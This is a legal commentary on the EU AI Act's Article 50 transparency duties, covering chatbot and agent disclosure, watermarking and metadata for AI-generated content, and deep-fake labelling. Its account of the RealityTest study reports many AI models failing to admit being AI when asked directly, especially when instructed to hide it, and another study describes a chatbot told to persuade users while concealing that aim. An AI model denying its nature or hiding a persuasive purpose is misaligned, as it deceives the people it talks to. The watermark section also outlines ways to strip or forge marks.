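Deleting point 7 saves providers little work, because they must write the full assessment anyway and could have taken a summary from it. But the public can no longer see why a provider thinks its system is exempt. If the vendor of the suitability summariser registered it as a preparatory tool, an employer would see the claimed condition in the database but not the mistaken reasoning behind it. The Commission encourages deployers to check the database before they buy a system. Article 6(4) entitles only authorities to demand the assessment, so an employer that wants to read it could make access a term of the contract.

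## Telling people that an AI system is at work

A chatbot that only answers applicants' questions about a vacancy isn't high-risk, but Article 50(1) still requires its provider to make sure applicants know they are dealing with an AI system. Article 50(3), on emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, applies to the deployer rather than the provider.

The duties fall on different companies because the maker of a chatbot can build a notice into every conversation, but only the shop that installs an age-estimating camera knows where customers will walk past it.

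### What counts as direct interaction

Article 50(1) covers an AI system if its provider intends it to interact directly with people, according to the July text of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). Interaction means a two-way exchange in writing, speech or physical actions. One question and one answer can be enough, and the AI may start the exchange. Voice assistants, customer-service bots, companion robots and bots on social networks all count. A face scanner that opens a door doesn't count because it only collects data. Spam filters, translation tools and recommender systems don't count either.

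The July text also excludes "single-turn route-planning tools", although a single prompt and reply can be an interaction. This is presumably because an exchange must have a "genuine conversational or responsive character", a phrase the Commission added after the consultation, and a list of directions lacks that character.

The interaction must also be direct. If a customer-service worker reads out an answer that an AI tool suggested, the customer is talking to the worker, so nobody has to mention the tool. But a company can't avoid the duty just by having someone available to step in. Where a service mixes AI replies with human ones, the customer must be told which replies come from the AI, unless a person has "properly reviewed" and sent them. The Commission doesn't say what counts as proper review, but an employee who approves 200 chat replies an hour is probably not doing enough.

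### Agents that contact other people

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to email five plumbers for quotes. Article 50(1) protects the plumbers as well as the user, even though they never chose to use the agent. The provider can't know in advance whom the agent will contact. The European Commission therefore expects providers to design and instruct agents to identify themselves wherever they are reasonably likely to reach a person, including someone acting for a company. A label at the top of the email would be enough. Messages that pass only between machines need no notice.

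The agent must also identify itself to its own user at the start of each new interaction and at key steps, such as when it asks for permission to buy something.

Mondaq's *Article 50 EU AI Act*, a legal commentary on the May draft, calls the rule on agents a notable expansion because the Act doesn't mention them. That seems overstated, since Article 50(1) already covers AI systems that interact directly with people, and an agent that emails a plumber does that. The July text does go further than the Act by requiring agents to disclose "the person on whose behalf they are acting", whereas Article 50(1) only requires that people learn they are interacting with an AI system.

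A plumber agreeing on a price benefits from knowing who is behind an agent. But someone whose agent asks a clinic what addiction treatment costs may want to stay anonymous, as they could if they phoned the clinic themselves. A provider that let its agent withhold their name then would have a good argument in court.

### When the AI is obvious

Providers don't have to give the notice if the use of AI is obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", given the circumstances and context. The European Commission bases this person on the "average consumer" of EU consumer law. General awareness that chatbots exist is not enough to exempt a provider. The provider must identify who is likely to encounter the system, including people the system isn't intended for, and consider what an average member of that audience would realise. A robotic voice or visible machinery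 makes the use of AI more obvious, while a human profile picture makes it less obvious.

The Commission's examples of obvious AI are:

- a coding assistant available only to professional developers
- an internal assistant for trained staff who know they are using AI
- a diagnostic aid for trained health professionals
- AI in a home appliance that only helps to operate the appliance
- a character in a single-player video game, if every player can tell that it is AI

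A lifelike robot pet, a realistic avatar in virtual reality and a helpdesk chatbot all need a notice.

The exception for obvious AI is harder to use when the audience includes children, elderly people or people with disabilities. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026), a provider could expect less awareness from the average member of such an audience. The July text keeps that rule but adds that a provider can't rely on the exception at all if the system is open to the public and that public includes vulnerable people to whom the AI is less obvious. It also limits the exception to cases with "almost no doubt left".

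This is stricter than the Act, which bases the test on a reasonably observant person, not on the person easiest to mislead. It also fits poorly with the appliance example, because children and elderly people use ovens too. Still, a notice can be a single line of text, so the provider of a public chatbot has little reason to contest this. Consumer law may require a company to disclose the AI anyway, for instance before selling a subscription to a virtual coach.

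A separate exception covers systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime, such as an AI undercover agent. It doesn't cover systems that the public can use to report crimes, so a bank's AI fraud hotline has to disclose that it is AI.

### What a valid notice looks like

Article 50(5) sets the same standard for both duties. The information must be clear and distinguishable, meet the applicable accessibility requirements, and reach people no later than their first interaction or exposure. The European Commission takes "clear and distinguishable" to mean that people can notice the information, understand it, and tell it apart from whatever surrounds it.

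| Accepted | Not enough alone |
|---|---|
| A banner with "You are interacting with an AI system" | A line in the terms and conditions or a manual |
| A first chatbot message that mentions AI | The word "assistant" |
| A spoken statement at the start of a call | A distinctive tone |
| An AI label at the top of an agent's email | A watermark that only software can read |
| | "Services on this website use AI" |
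| | "This system uses LLMs" |

Some evidence supports rejecting vague names. *Message Humanness as a Predictor of AI’s Perception as Human* (Suzuki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a trial in which 92 women in the United States exchanged text messages about heart attacks with a chatbot. It introduced itself as "HeartBot" but didn't say it was AI. In a survey four to six weeks later, 31 of the women (34%) said they thought they had texted a human. The sample is small, and some of the women may have forgotten the name by then, but a name with "bot" in it evidently didn't make it clear to all of them that they were texting a machine.

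One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough. The Commission thinks reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier settings, including AI companions, conversations with vulnerable people, financial or health advice, and complaint handling. It also warns that too many notices lead people to ignore them.

Article 50 creates no new accessibility rules, so a provider has to check which existing EU rules cover its product. If children may use the system, the notice must also be simple enough for them to understand.

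### Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation

Under Article 50(3), the deployer of a biometric categorisation system must inform everyone exposed to it, including children, even when its use is obvious. The European Commission applies this duty to any biometric categorisation that the Act allows, including by age or gender, whether or not the system is high-risk. For example, a vending machine that estimates a customer's age is neither banned nor high-risk, but it still needs a notice.

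The notice only has to tell people that the system is operating. Data protection law separately requires the deployer to explain why it processes their data. The Commission's examples are a message before a computer game starts, telling players that the game will record their faces to capture their emotions, and a sign at every entrance to an exhibition room where cameras sort visitors by age.

The duty also covers systems that analyse recordings afterwards, but the Commission doesn't explain how the deadline applies to them. If a call centre records calls in March and decides in June to run emotion recognition on them, it can no longer tell the callers during the call. The best reading is that the call centre must inform them before it starts the analysis, which is when the system first processes their voices.

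Police and others do not have to give the notice where the law permits them to use such systems to detect, prevent or investigate crime, subject to safeguards. "Permitted" is looser than "authorised" in Article 50(1), so general rules on police powers can be enough.

The Commission confirms in a footnote that the transition rule for older high-risk systems doesn't exempt them from the transparency duties. Until the high-risk rules start in December 2027, being told that the system is in use is therefore the Act's main protection for people subject to emotion recognition outside workplaces and schools.

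### What the consultation changed

The Commission hardly changed its guidance on Article 50(3) between May and July. Most of the changes concern Article 50(1) and mainly add to what providers must do.

| Point | Transparency draft (May) | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed AI and human replies | Not covered | Notice for AI replies, unless a person properly reviews and sends them |
| AI agents | Identify themselves where contact with a person is likely | Also name the person they act for |
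| A user asks whether it is AI | Disclosure encouraged | Disclosure required |
| A single notice at the start | May be inadequate in long or sensitive conversations | Usually enough, with a longer list of settings that need reminders |
| Vulnerable people in the audience | Lower the awareness expected of the average person | Can also rule out the "obvious" exception |
| Video game characters | Obvious | Obvious only in some single-player games |
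| Staff assistants and home appliances | Not mentioned | Obvious, within limits |
| Crime exception | Could cover banks and security firms; the law had to specify the AI system | Mentions only public authorities; the law need not specify the system |
| Age and gender categorisation | Covered by implication | Named as examples |

Companies gained a clear statement that one notice is normally enough, and a few more examples of when AI is obvious. The duty to disclose when a user asks may be the hardest change to comply with, because it depends on the system's replies during a conversation and not on a fixed banner.

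### Whether people notice, and what they do with it

People seem to notice a prominent label. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults chat with a bot that argued for one of 60 policies. They ran the experiment in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 began to apply. One group saw no label. Another saw an AI label on a card before the chat and on a banner throughout, and 97.8% of that group recalled it afterwards. That figure probably overstates slightly how many people noticed the label, since 29.5% of those who saw no label also remembered one.

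Participants learned almost nothing new from the label, because at least 98% of every group knew they had talked to an AI chatbot. The label didn't make them more sceptical either. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without the label and by 13.1 points with it. A third group also saw the bot's instructions, including that it should try to persuade them and hide that aim, and their support rose by only 6.3 points.

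This is a problem for Article 50(1), which is meant to help people judge how far to trust what an AI system tells them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, under which people must be told who is paying for an advertisement. However, requiring chatbots to reveal their purpose would take a change in the law.

The result also comes from a typed chat in which the bot was easy to recognise. A small label can be much less effective. In the online experiment *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, 58.5% of participants who read a text with an AI source label said it gave no source. A notice is more informative when people are unsure whether they are dealing with a human or an AI. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute surveyed 503 UK adults for *RealityTest* (2026), and 62.6% had wondered about this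 at some point, mostly in customer service.

The researchers then gave 784 people from 49 countries imaginary conversations and asked what they would say to find out whether they were talking to an AI. Only 31% of the replies were direct questions. Others were questions about the speaker's life or tasks that a machine might fail. The researchers put the direct questions to AI models playing roles such as a bank's customer-service agent. The share of answers disclosing that the speaker was an AI ranged from 8% to 92% across 17 text models, and from 10% to 57% across six speech models. Instructing the models never to admit to being AI cut the rate to between 3% and 27%, even for those that had disclosed it most often.

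Newer models may do better, but a provider can't assume that its system will answer honestly when someone asks whether it is an AI. The provider has to test the finished product with the instructions that its customers are likely to add.

Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disclosure By Design* that developers should make the model itself answer truthfully when asked whether it is an AI, because a deployer can leave out a banner and a phone call has no screen to show one. Article 50(1) of the Act binds only the provider, so a deployer that switches off the notice breaks no express duty under that paragraph, and it isn't clear that removing a banner would make the deployer a provider. Providers should therefore make the notice hard to remove and forbid deployers to remove it.

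### A bank's phone agent

Suppose a bank commissions a voice agent for its customer line and runs it under its own name, which makes the bank both provider and deployer. The agent sounds human and any customer can call, so the bank can't treat it as obvious that callers are speaking to an AI. The agent can give valid notice by saying "You're speaking to an AI system" at the start of the call. "Hello, I'm Anna, your assistant" is not a valid notice, and neither is a clause in the account agreement.

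Because the call is a complaint, the bank should plan to remind the customer that the agent is AI if the call runs long. If the customer asks whether Anna is a real person, the agent has to say that it is AI. The July text also requires disclosure when someone seems confused about the AI, so if the customer asks which branch Anna works at, the agent should say that it is AI and not invent a branch.

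When the AI agent transfers the call to an employee, Article 50(1) doesn't require the bank to say that a human has taken over, but doing so would be sensible because the customer has just been told they are speaking to an AI. The customer needs no further notice if the AI then only suggests answers on the employee's screen. If the employee only listens while the AI agent keeps talking, the customer is still dealing with an AI system and has to know it. The bank should also repeat the notice if the employee hands the call back to the AI agent, for example to order a new card.

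The bank may have to give a second notice, depending on why the agent transferred the call. If the agent reacted to the words "I want to speak to someone", it used no emotion recognition. If it detected anger in the customer's voice, Article 50(3) applies, and the bank must tell the customer about the emotion recognition before it begins, most easily in the greeting. The bank should also make sure that the emotion recognition software stops running when the employee picks up, or analyses only the customer's voice, because the Act bans employers from tracking their workers' moods.

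## Marking AI-generated content so that machines can detect it

Article 50(2) requires providers of AI systems that generate or manipulate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. A notice to the user, like one at the start of a phone call, would not reach the millions of people who may see a synthetic photograph without having used the system that made it. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December.

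In the July text, the European Commission requires providers to meet separate obligations for marking and detection. A newspaper can't use a hidden mark that only the image generator's maker can read, so the provider must also offer a way to check for the mark and get an answer people can understand.

The provider's duty to mark AI-generated content doesn't depend on what the user does with it. Someone who makes a fake picture of a relative for a Christmas card doesn't have to label it, but the provider must still mark the file.

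### Which outputs need a mark

Content needs a mark even if AI made only part of it, such as one person in an otherwise genuine photograph. Virtual reality counts as video. The marking duty covers an email that an AI agent writes to a person, but not the agent's intermediate reasoning or its clicks on websites. It also does not cover a music playlist, because the AI only selects songs that already exist.

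Source code needs no mark because it is meant for computers to run. The European Commission also exempts comments in ordinary language that form an integral part of the code, and short outputs such as single words, image captions and interface labels. It sets no word limit, but a fake restaurant review of three sentences is clearly longer than these examples, so it seems to need a mark. Current techniques can hardly mark text that short, as explained below.

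Some business tools are exempt from marking if their output is strictly technical, only a limited group of professionals will see it, and safeguards keep it inside the company. An engineering drawing for the factory floor could qualify, but an advertisement couldn't. However, an agency's intermediate versions of an advertisement need no marks.

### Editing that needs no mark

Article 50(2) exempts AI that assists with standard editing, AI that doesn't substantially alter the input or its meaning, and AI that the law authorises for fighting crime. Correcting grammar, reducing noise in a recording and removing red-eye from a photograph don't require a mark. Summarising an article requires one, as does swapping a face or adding a person to a picture in a way that changes its meaning.

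In May, the European Commission (2026) wanted marks on AI translations, blurred faces, deleted backgrounds and colourised black-and-white photographs, but by July it had exempted all four.

Blurring a face to protect someone's privacy is an easy case for exemption, because nobody will mistake the blur for reality. Translation is harder because it keeps the meaning but replaces every word, and the most natural reading of the Act is that a system is exempt only if it leaves both the input and its meaning substantially intact. Exempting translation is still sensible, since a reader of a translated novel isn't misled about who thought of the story, but a court might not accept it. Exempting colourisation is more doubtful, because the AI adds information that the original photograph didn't contain.

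Deleting a background can also change what a picture means. For example, removing the empty hall from a photo of a politician giving a speech hides the lack of an audience. The Commission lists background deletion as exempt without conditions, but its general test is whether an edit affects meaning, style or intent. Providers would be wise to apply that test to background deletions rather than rely on the listed exemption.

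Many programs can make both minor and major edits. For these programs, the exception applies to each output separately, so the software has to determine which kind of edit the user made. Marking everything would be simpler, and the July text doesn't forbid it. But if a spellchecked essay carries the same mark as one that AI wrote from scratch, a teacher can't learn much from the mark.

### The May and July texts compared

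| Point | Transparency draft (May) | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Combining techniques | Required for now, because no single technique is good enough | One technique is allowed if it meets all the legal requirements |
| Translation, blurred faces, colourised images | Mark | No mark |
| Source code | Excluded, without a definition | Excluded, along with its comments and configuration files |
| Short text | Short sequences of characters excluded | Same, with examples such as single words and captions |
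| Detection tools | The provider's own or someone else's, if interoperable | A public industry standard where one exists, with other tools only until then |
| Business tools | Exempt under conditions | Same, but never if the system is public or consumer-facing |
| Live content that nobody records, as in games | Exempt if people know it is AI | Exempt only if marking is also technically infeasible |

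The first change is a smaller relaxation than it seems. Between the two texts, the Commission published the final Code of Practice, which requires signatories to put two kinds of mark on most content. In the July text, the Commission expects providers that haven't signed the Code to compare their own measures with it, so a provider that uses only one technique should be ready to explain why that is enough.

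### When the model and the application come from different companies

Suppose a start-up sells a greeting-card app built on another company's image model. The start-up offers the finished AI system under its own name, so it is the provider and Article 50(2) applies to it. Supplying the model does not by itself make the other company subject to that article.

The start-up can rely on a watermark that the model already adds, or buy a marking service from a specialist, but it still has to show that its own output complies. If the app shrinks each picture and saves it in a new format, it may damage or delete the marks, so the start-up should test the cards that customers download.

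The Commission encourages model makers to build marking into their models, which makes sense because one company can then do the work for thousands of apps. For the most powerful general-purpose models, marking may also be part of the separate duty to reduce systemic risks. A company that retrains someone else's image generator and puts it into service under its own name takes on the marking duty for the new version.

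Article 50 does not exempt free and open-source AI systems. But it doesn't cover an open-source model that isn't a complete system, and anyone with the skill to run such a model can produce unmarked images. People who can edit a system's code may also be able to switch off the step that adds the marks.

### Four requirements, as far as technically feasible

Article 50(2) requires technical solutions to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. The European Commission explains the terms as follows:

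- **Effective:** people can use the solution to tell the system's output from other content.
- **Reliable:** it identifies that output accurately under normal conditions.
- **Robust:** it still does so after ordinary changes, such as compression, and after deliberate attacks.
- **Interoperable:** detection works across different companies' systems and marking techniques.

Providers must meet these requirements only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. They needn't use experimental techniques. But feasibility is objective, so a small company can't argue that something is infeasible because its own engineers don't know how to do it.

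### Signed metadata

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the content, such as the date in a digital photograph. To mark an image with metadata, the generator adds a record stating that AI made the image. The generator then calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the image or the record, and signs it with a private key that only the provider holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the signature is valid and the hash still matches, the image and the record have not changed since the provider signed them.

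This gives a clear answer with almost no risk of a false alarm, and it already has an industry standard, C2PA. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) describes Google's work to speed up the standard's adoption.

The record is separate from the picture itself, so it can be lost. A screenshot produces a new file with the same picture and no record, and some websites delete metadata when users upload images. A missing record therefore doesn't show whether AI made the picture. Text copied from a chat window can't carry metadata. When a generator runs on a user's own computer, anyone who extracts the private key can sign files in the provider's name.

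### Watermarks in images and sound

A watermark is part of the content itself. In a simple version, a secret key produces a pattern of pluses and minuses, one for each pixel. The generator brightens each "plus" pixel and darkens each "minus" pixel by one step on a scale of 256, a change too small for people to see. To find the mark, a detector adds up the brightness of the "plus" pixels and subtracts that of the "minus" pixels. The two sums roughly cancel out in an ordinary image, but in a marked one the change to each pixel increases the result.

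Suppose an image has a million pixels, and their brightness typically varies by 50 steps. The watermark shifts the detector's score by 1,000,000, which is 20 times the normal chance variation of 50,000. If someone crops the image to 10,000 pixels, the shift is 10,000, only twice the chance variation of 5,000. About one unmarked crop in 44 would score that high by chance, so the score is no longer strong evidence of a watermark.

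Modern watermarks are more sophisticated and often use neural networks to place and read the pattern, but a small sample still contains less of it. Audio watermarks make similarly tiny changes across a recording.

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) lists ordinary operations that a mark should survive. Compression and added noise change the pixels' values, which blurs the mark's pattern. Rotating, mirroring or cropping an image moves the pixels, so the detector may look for the pattern in the wrong places. Changing the pitch or speed of a recording has the same effect. Printing and scanning a picture, or filming a screen, both changes the pixels' values and moves them.

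Deliberate attacks are harder to resist. An attacker can have another AI model redraw the picture, which keeps what people see but replaces the fine detail that holds the watermark. An attacker can also copy a watermark onto a genuine photograph. This may be more harmful, because a politician caught on camera could then use a detection tool's result to claim that the photograph is AI-generated.

### Watermarks in text

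A watermark in text has to influence the choice of words, because there are no pixels to adjust. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In one common method, before choosing each token, the system uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary at random into two halves, called green and red. It then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. The result reads normally, but a detector with the key can repeat the divisions and count the green tokens.

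About half the tokens in unmarked text should be green, so a passage of 200 tokens should have 100, give or take about 7. If a watermarked passage has 130, that is good evidence of the watermark, because an unmarked passage would have at least that many by chance less than once in 50,000 times. But if the passage has only 40 tokens and the same 65% are green, it has 26 green tokens instead of the expected 20, and about one unmarked passage in 25 would have at least that many.

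If someone rewrites the 200-token passage so that half of its tokens no longer favour green, the expected number of green tokens falls from 130 to 115, which about one in 50 unmarked passages would reach. Translating the text into another language and back could remove the watermark almost entirely. The method is also weak where the model has little choice of words, as in a quotation or a list of dates.

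Even with a low error rate, checking many texts can lead to false accusations. If a university checked a million human-written essays and flagged those with at least 130 green tokens in 200, it could wrongly accuse more than a dozen students.

Bontcheva and colleagues require watermarks in plain text only if it is longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. Most product reviews and social media comments are shorter than that. Plain text also can't carry metadata, so companies that follow the Code don't have to mark these outputs at all. The July text doesn't exclude short reviews from Article 50(2), so the legal justification for leaving them unmarked has to be that marking them isn't yet technically feasible. That justification will weaken as the techniques improve, and Bontcheva and colleagues expect the threshold to fall.

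### Logs and fingerprints

A provider can also keep a record of what its system has produced. For text, logging stores each output word for word. For images and sound, fingerprinting reduces each output to a compact description that stays much the same after small alterations. The provider can then compare a suspicious file with these records. This works even for a screenshot, because the file doesn't need to contain a mark.

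A log covers only the outputs of the system that kept it. Heavy editing can stop a fingerprint from matching, two similar pictures can match by mistake, and the records become expensive to store and search. The records also create a privacy risk, since people use AI to write medical letters and messages to their families.

For these reasons, the Code makes logging and fingerprinting optional and accepts neither as sufficient on its own. Signatories that keep logs must let users control what goes into them. This control is right for privacy, but someone planning a fraud could presumably use it to stay out of the log.

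Forensic detection looks for traces that AI generation tends to leave in content, so it works without marks or records. In June 2026, Bontcheva and colleagues didn't consider it mature enough to meet the legal requirements, so it is also optional.

### What providers promise under the Code

The European Commission published the final Code on 10 June 2026 (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The Code's first section is for providers, and the second is for deployers and covers visible labels.

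Signatories must mark audio, images, video and text in files such as PDFs with two layers, signed metadata and an invisible watermark. A watermark can survive a screenshot that removes the metadata, but intact metadata identifies AI-generated content with more certainty. One layer is enough for plain text, and for products such as car navigation systems if technical barriers keep the output inside the product. A signatory may switch to a single technique if it can show that the technique performs at least as well as the two layers.

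When users upload marked files for editing, providers must also, where feasible, leave the existing metadata in place. Their terms of use must forbid users from removing it, although for open-source systems a note in the documentation is enough. Providers may not sell or promote tools meant to defeat the marks.

The detection tool must be free to use. If the tool is expensive to run, providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests, but they may never charge authorities, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers or civil society groups. A provider must delete uploaded content immediately after checking it. If it replaces the tool, the new one must recognise the old marks. If it closes down without a replacement, it must hand the tool to the authorities.

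The Code lets providers restrict the detector for watermarks in plain text to verified experts, because its results can mislead. This exception is hard to reconcile with the July text, in which the Commission says that detection must be available to the people who may see the content and mentions no such restriction. The restriction is understandable given the error rates possible with short passages, but it may leave ordinary readers with no way to check whether AI wrote an article, although Article 50(2) is meant to help them.

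### The assessment and the signatories

Under Article 50(7), as amended by the Omnibus, the Commission assesses whether following a code is an adequate way to comply with the duties the code covers. If the Commission finds a code inadequate, it can set common rules that bind all providers and deployers subject to those duties, whether or not they have signed the code.

The Commission issued a positive assessment of the Code of Practice on 8 July 2026, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, endorsed the assessment the next day, according to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a law firm notice. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board adopted Code of Practice* (2026) gives 9 July as the date of adoption, but that refers to the assessment, since the text of the Code had been final for a month.

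Authorities will now mainly check whether signatories do what the Code requires. Other providers have to show that their own measures are adequate, and European Commission guidance on the Code warns that different national authorities will assess these measures individually. The Commission slightly overstates the benefit of signing when it calls this a "legally certain" way to demonstrate compliance, because the Code itself states that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

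By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers and 219 had signed the one for deployers, according to the European Commission (2026). There were 266 signatories in total, so 56 signed both sections. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as the image company Black Forest Labs and the video company Synthesia.

Amazon, Apple, Adobe, xAI, Midjourney and ElevenLabs are not on the list, but their absence doesn't show that they fail to mark their content. In a passage about Google's SynthID watermark, Massin names Apple and ElevenLabs among the AI developers that Google works with to promote trust across platforms. The total of 103 also doesn't measure how much AI-generated content carries marks, because a few large generators matter far more than dozens of small signatories, and the section for providers includes an airline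 and the Barcelona Provincial Council.

### Whether current techniques are good enough

No technique available today fully meets all four requirements. Bontcheva and colleagues say this is true for most content that can spread online, and therefore require two layers of marking. But the law requires only what is feasible, so a provider can comply with imperfect marks if nothing better is ready for use.

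For images, sound and video, two layers of marking should survive much of the ordinary copying and compression online, but they are much less likely to survive a determined attempt to remove them. Marking is less reliable for plain text, which has only a watermark that paraphrasing can weaken, and short text has no marking at all.

Interoperability is also incomplete. Metadata has a common standard, but watermarks don't, so a journalist with a suspicious picture may have to try one company's detector after another. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to adopt a standard way to send a query to the right detector, add a public "signpost" to the content that shows which detector to use, build a shared detector, or find a comparable solution. Interoperability is one of the Act's four requirements, and until that date signatories can follow the Code without fully meeting it. This is lawful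 only if full interoperability isn't feasible yet.

Making detection more open can also make marks less robust. The Commission would ideally like detectors that anyone can run on their own device. With the simple image watermark described above, such a detector would contain the secret pattern. Anyone who extracted the pattern could subtract it from a fake or add it to a genuine photograph. Even without the pattern, an attacker could keep editing a fake until the detector stopped finding the mark. An online detector can limit the number of attempts, as the Code recommends, but people must upload their files to it.

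The most serious problem is that nobody has defined how good a mark must be. The Code requires "low error rates" but gives no figure, either for ordinary conditions or after an attack. There are no recognised benchmarks yet, so providers use their own to test their marks. They must document how they comply and show this to the authorities on request, but the Code doesn't expressly require them to publish the results. Two signatories whose watermarks differ greatly in quality could therefore both claim to comply, and outsiders would struggle to compare them. The AI Office should make common tests a priority, with published error rates after specific operations such as cropping an image by half or paraphrasing a page of text.

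Better tests wouldn't help with content that never had a mark. If a signatory's generator produced a fake photograph of a minister taking a bribe, a newspaper may find the watermark even after someone has taken a screenshot and posted it online. But if the photograph came from a modified open-source model, the newspaper will find nothing, just as it would with a real photograph. The platform that carries the picture has no duty under Article 50 to preserve marks or look for them, though the Commission strongly encourages it to preserve them. Detection tools should therefore report "no mark found" and never "not AI-generated", because the second result would help a forger pass off a fake as real.

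## Labelling deep fakes and published text

Article 50(4) also requires deployers, who decide what to publish, to label deep fakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. People must be able to see or hear these labels, because few readers who see a fake photograph of a minister will run it through a detection tool.

A company can be a deployer without operating the software itself if it decides how and for what purpose to use the AI. If a carmaker commissions an advertisement and leaves the use of AI to its agency, the agency is the deployer. The agency's designers aren't separate deployers, and a television channel that only broadcasts the advertisement isn't a deployer either. A studio outside the EU has to label a deep fake that it posts on the open internet, because it can foresee that people in the EU will see it.

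### The definition of a deep fake

Under Article 3(60), a deep fake is an image, audio recording or video that AI has generated or altered. It must resemble existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and falsely appear authentic or truthful. The definition excludes text and photographs faked without AI.

Resemblance means a high level of similarity, judged by distinctive features, but not an exact copy. The list of subjects covers almost everything, since the European Commission takes "entities" to mean animals and other living things.

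The word "existing" is more contentious. The Commission takes it to include anything that could plausibly exist or have existed, so a realistic video of an invented doctor can be a deep fake. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* (2026), a law firm's note on the May draft, confirms that the video does not have to show an identifiable person. interface's *Position Statement*, a think tank's reply to the consultation, compares this reading with the Act's definition. The two are hard to reconcile, because the Commission's reading extends "existing" to people who have never existed.

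The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the rule, since a fake of an invented doctor can mislead patients as well as a fake of a real one. A court might still require the content to resemble something real. That would change fewer results than it seems, because a fake picture of invented protesters in front of the real Brandenburg Gate would still resemble an existing place.

Content is authentic if it came about the way it appears to have, and truthful if what it shows is correct. Failing either test is enough to make it a deep fake. In one of the Commission's examples, a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulates staff on last year's results. Even if the results are accurate and the executive approved every word, the video is a deep fake because the executive never gave the speech.

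Under the draft guidelines, whether content is a deep fake doesn't depend on the deployer's intention. It can be enough that the content would fool children or elderly people, if they are foreseeably part of the audience. For chatbots, the standard under Article 50(1) is the average person.

| | Deep fake | Not a deep fake |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | Cloned podcast presenters discussing the news | An AI voice for an audiobook character, if it doesn't deceive listeners about the narrator |
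| Picture | An altered scene with two real footballers outside a stadium | A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower |
| Video | Someone who looks like a politician giving a speech | Mice arguing about cheese |
| Film | A digital replica of a dead actor | Real actors in front of an AI-generated prairie |
| Advertisement | A product that looks better than the real one | A real car in an AI-generated landscape, if the car itself is shown accurately |

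### Retouched photographs and flattering advertisements

The European Commission says small edits don't create a deep fake, and its examples are colour correction, noise reduction, cosmetic adjustments and removing a passer-by. It is stricter about journalism, where substantial changes to the background can affect what people believe. A hotel can remove a stranger from a picture of its pool without labelling it, but a newspaper that removed a protester from a picture of a minister's visit would probably have to label the picture.

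The line is harder for advertisers to draw, because the Commission exempts cosmetic enhancements but counts an AI-generated product image as a deep fake if it misleads buyers, for example by making the product "more appealing" than in real life, which food photographers have done for decades. The best test is whether the change affects what the buyer expects to get. Brightening the lighting on a burger should therefore not make the image a deep fake, but using AI to thicken the burger should. Article 50(4) requires no label if a retoucher thickens the burger without AI, although the law on misleading advertising applies either way.

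Labelling is also relevant to estate agents. The European Commission's *EU Icons for labelling AI-generated content* gives a photograph of an empty flat with furniture added by AI as an example of content to label.

### Art, satire and fiction

If a deep fake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work, the deployer must still disclose it, but in a way that doesn't hamper the display or enjoyment of the work. For example, a film-maker who digitally rejuvenates an actor doesn't have to keep an "AI" label on screen throughout the film.

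To decide whether a work "evidently" qualifies, the European Commission looks at its style, where it is published and what the audience expects, and excludes anything whose nature is ambiguous. A humorous image that puts a real politician in an absurd scene to criticise a policy qualifies. A realistic video of the Holocaust on social media doesn't, and neither does a video of a synthetic influencer that only demonstrates a sponsored product.

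In the May draft, the European Commission excluded content from the lighter duty if its purpose was primarily informative or commercial. The July text excludes only content that is exclusively informative or commercial, which helps makers of inventive advertisements. But the Commission added that where a work is both informative and creative, the informative character "should always prevail". Applied strictly, this would deny the lighter duty to much political satire, which often informs people about real events. The Commission's example of the politician suggests that it didn't intend this result, and it should have said so.

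It is also unclear what the lighter disclosure looks like. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) notes the lack of detailed guidance. The May draft ruled out disclosure in the end credits, but the Commission deleted that sentence in July and now says only that the timing should take account of the particular features of creative works. Because the Act still requires disclosure no later than first exposure, a notice in the opening credits is safe, but one in the end credits is risky.

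Neither kind of label makes a deep fake lawful. The deployer must still comply with data protection and copyright law and respect people's rights over their own image and voice.

### Private users and paid influencers

The Commission reversed its position on private users between May and July. Under the May draft, someone who made a deep fake of the local mayor to criticise a council decision and shared it publicly had to label it. Under the July text, the labelling duty does not cover deep fakes that individuals post on social media in a personal capacity. Garina's article, written in June, gives the May rule.

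The Act gives some support to both positions. Article 2(10) exempts only "purely personal" activity, and a public post about a mayor is hardly that. But Article 3(4), which defines a deployer, leaves out the word "purely". Under the July reading, ordinary people have no legal duty to label the political jokes they share, but they can also post a convincing fake of a candidate on the eve of an election without a label, unless another law requires one.

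Activity is professional if it brings a person an economic benefit on a regular basis, or if it is part of a business, trade or freelance work. An influencer who is paid to praise a face cream must therefore label a deep fake that shows a celebrity using the cream. Someone with an ordinary day job whose channel of political deep fakes earns advertising money every month most likely has to label them too. A hobbyist who receives one free pair of trainers is probably still a private user, but a single paid contract could count as freelance work. A political party's duty to label also covers volunteers who make deep fakes on its behalf.

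### Text that informs the public

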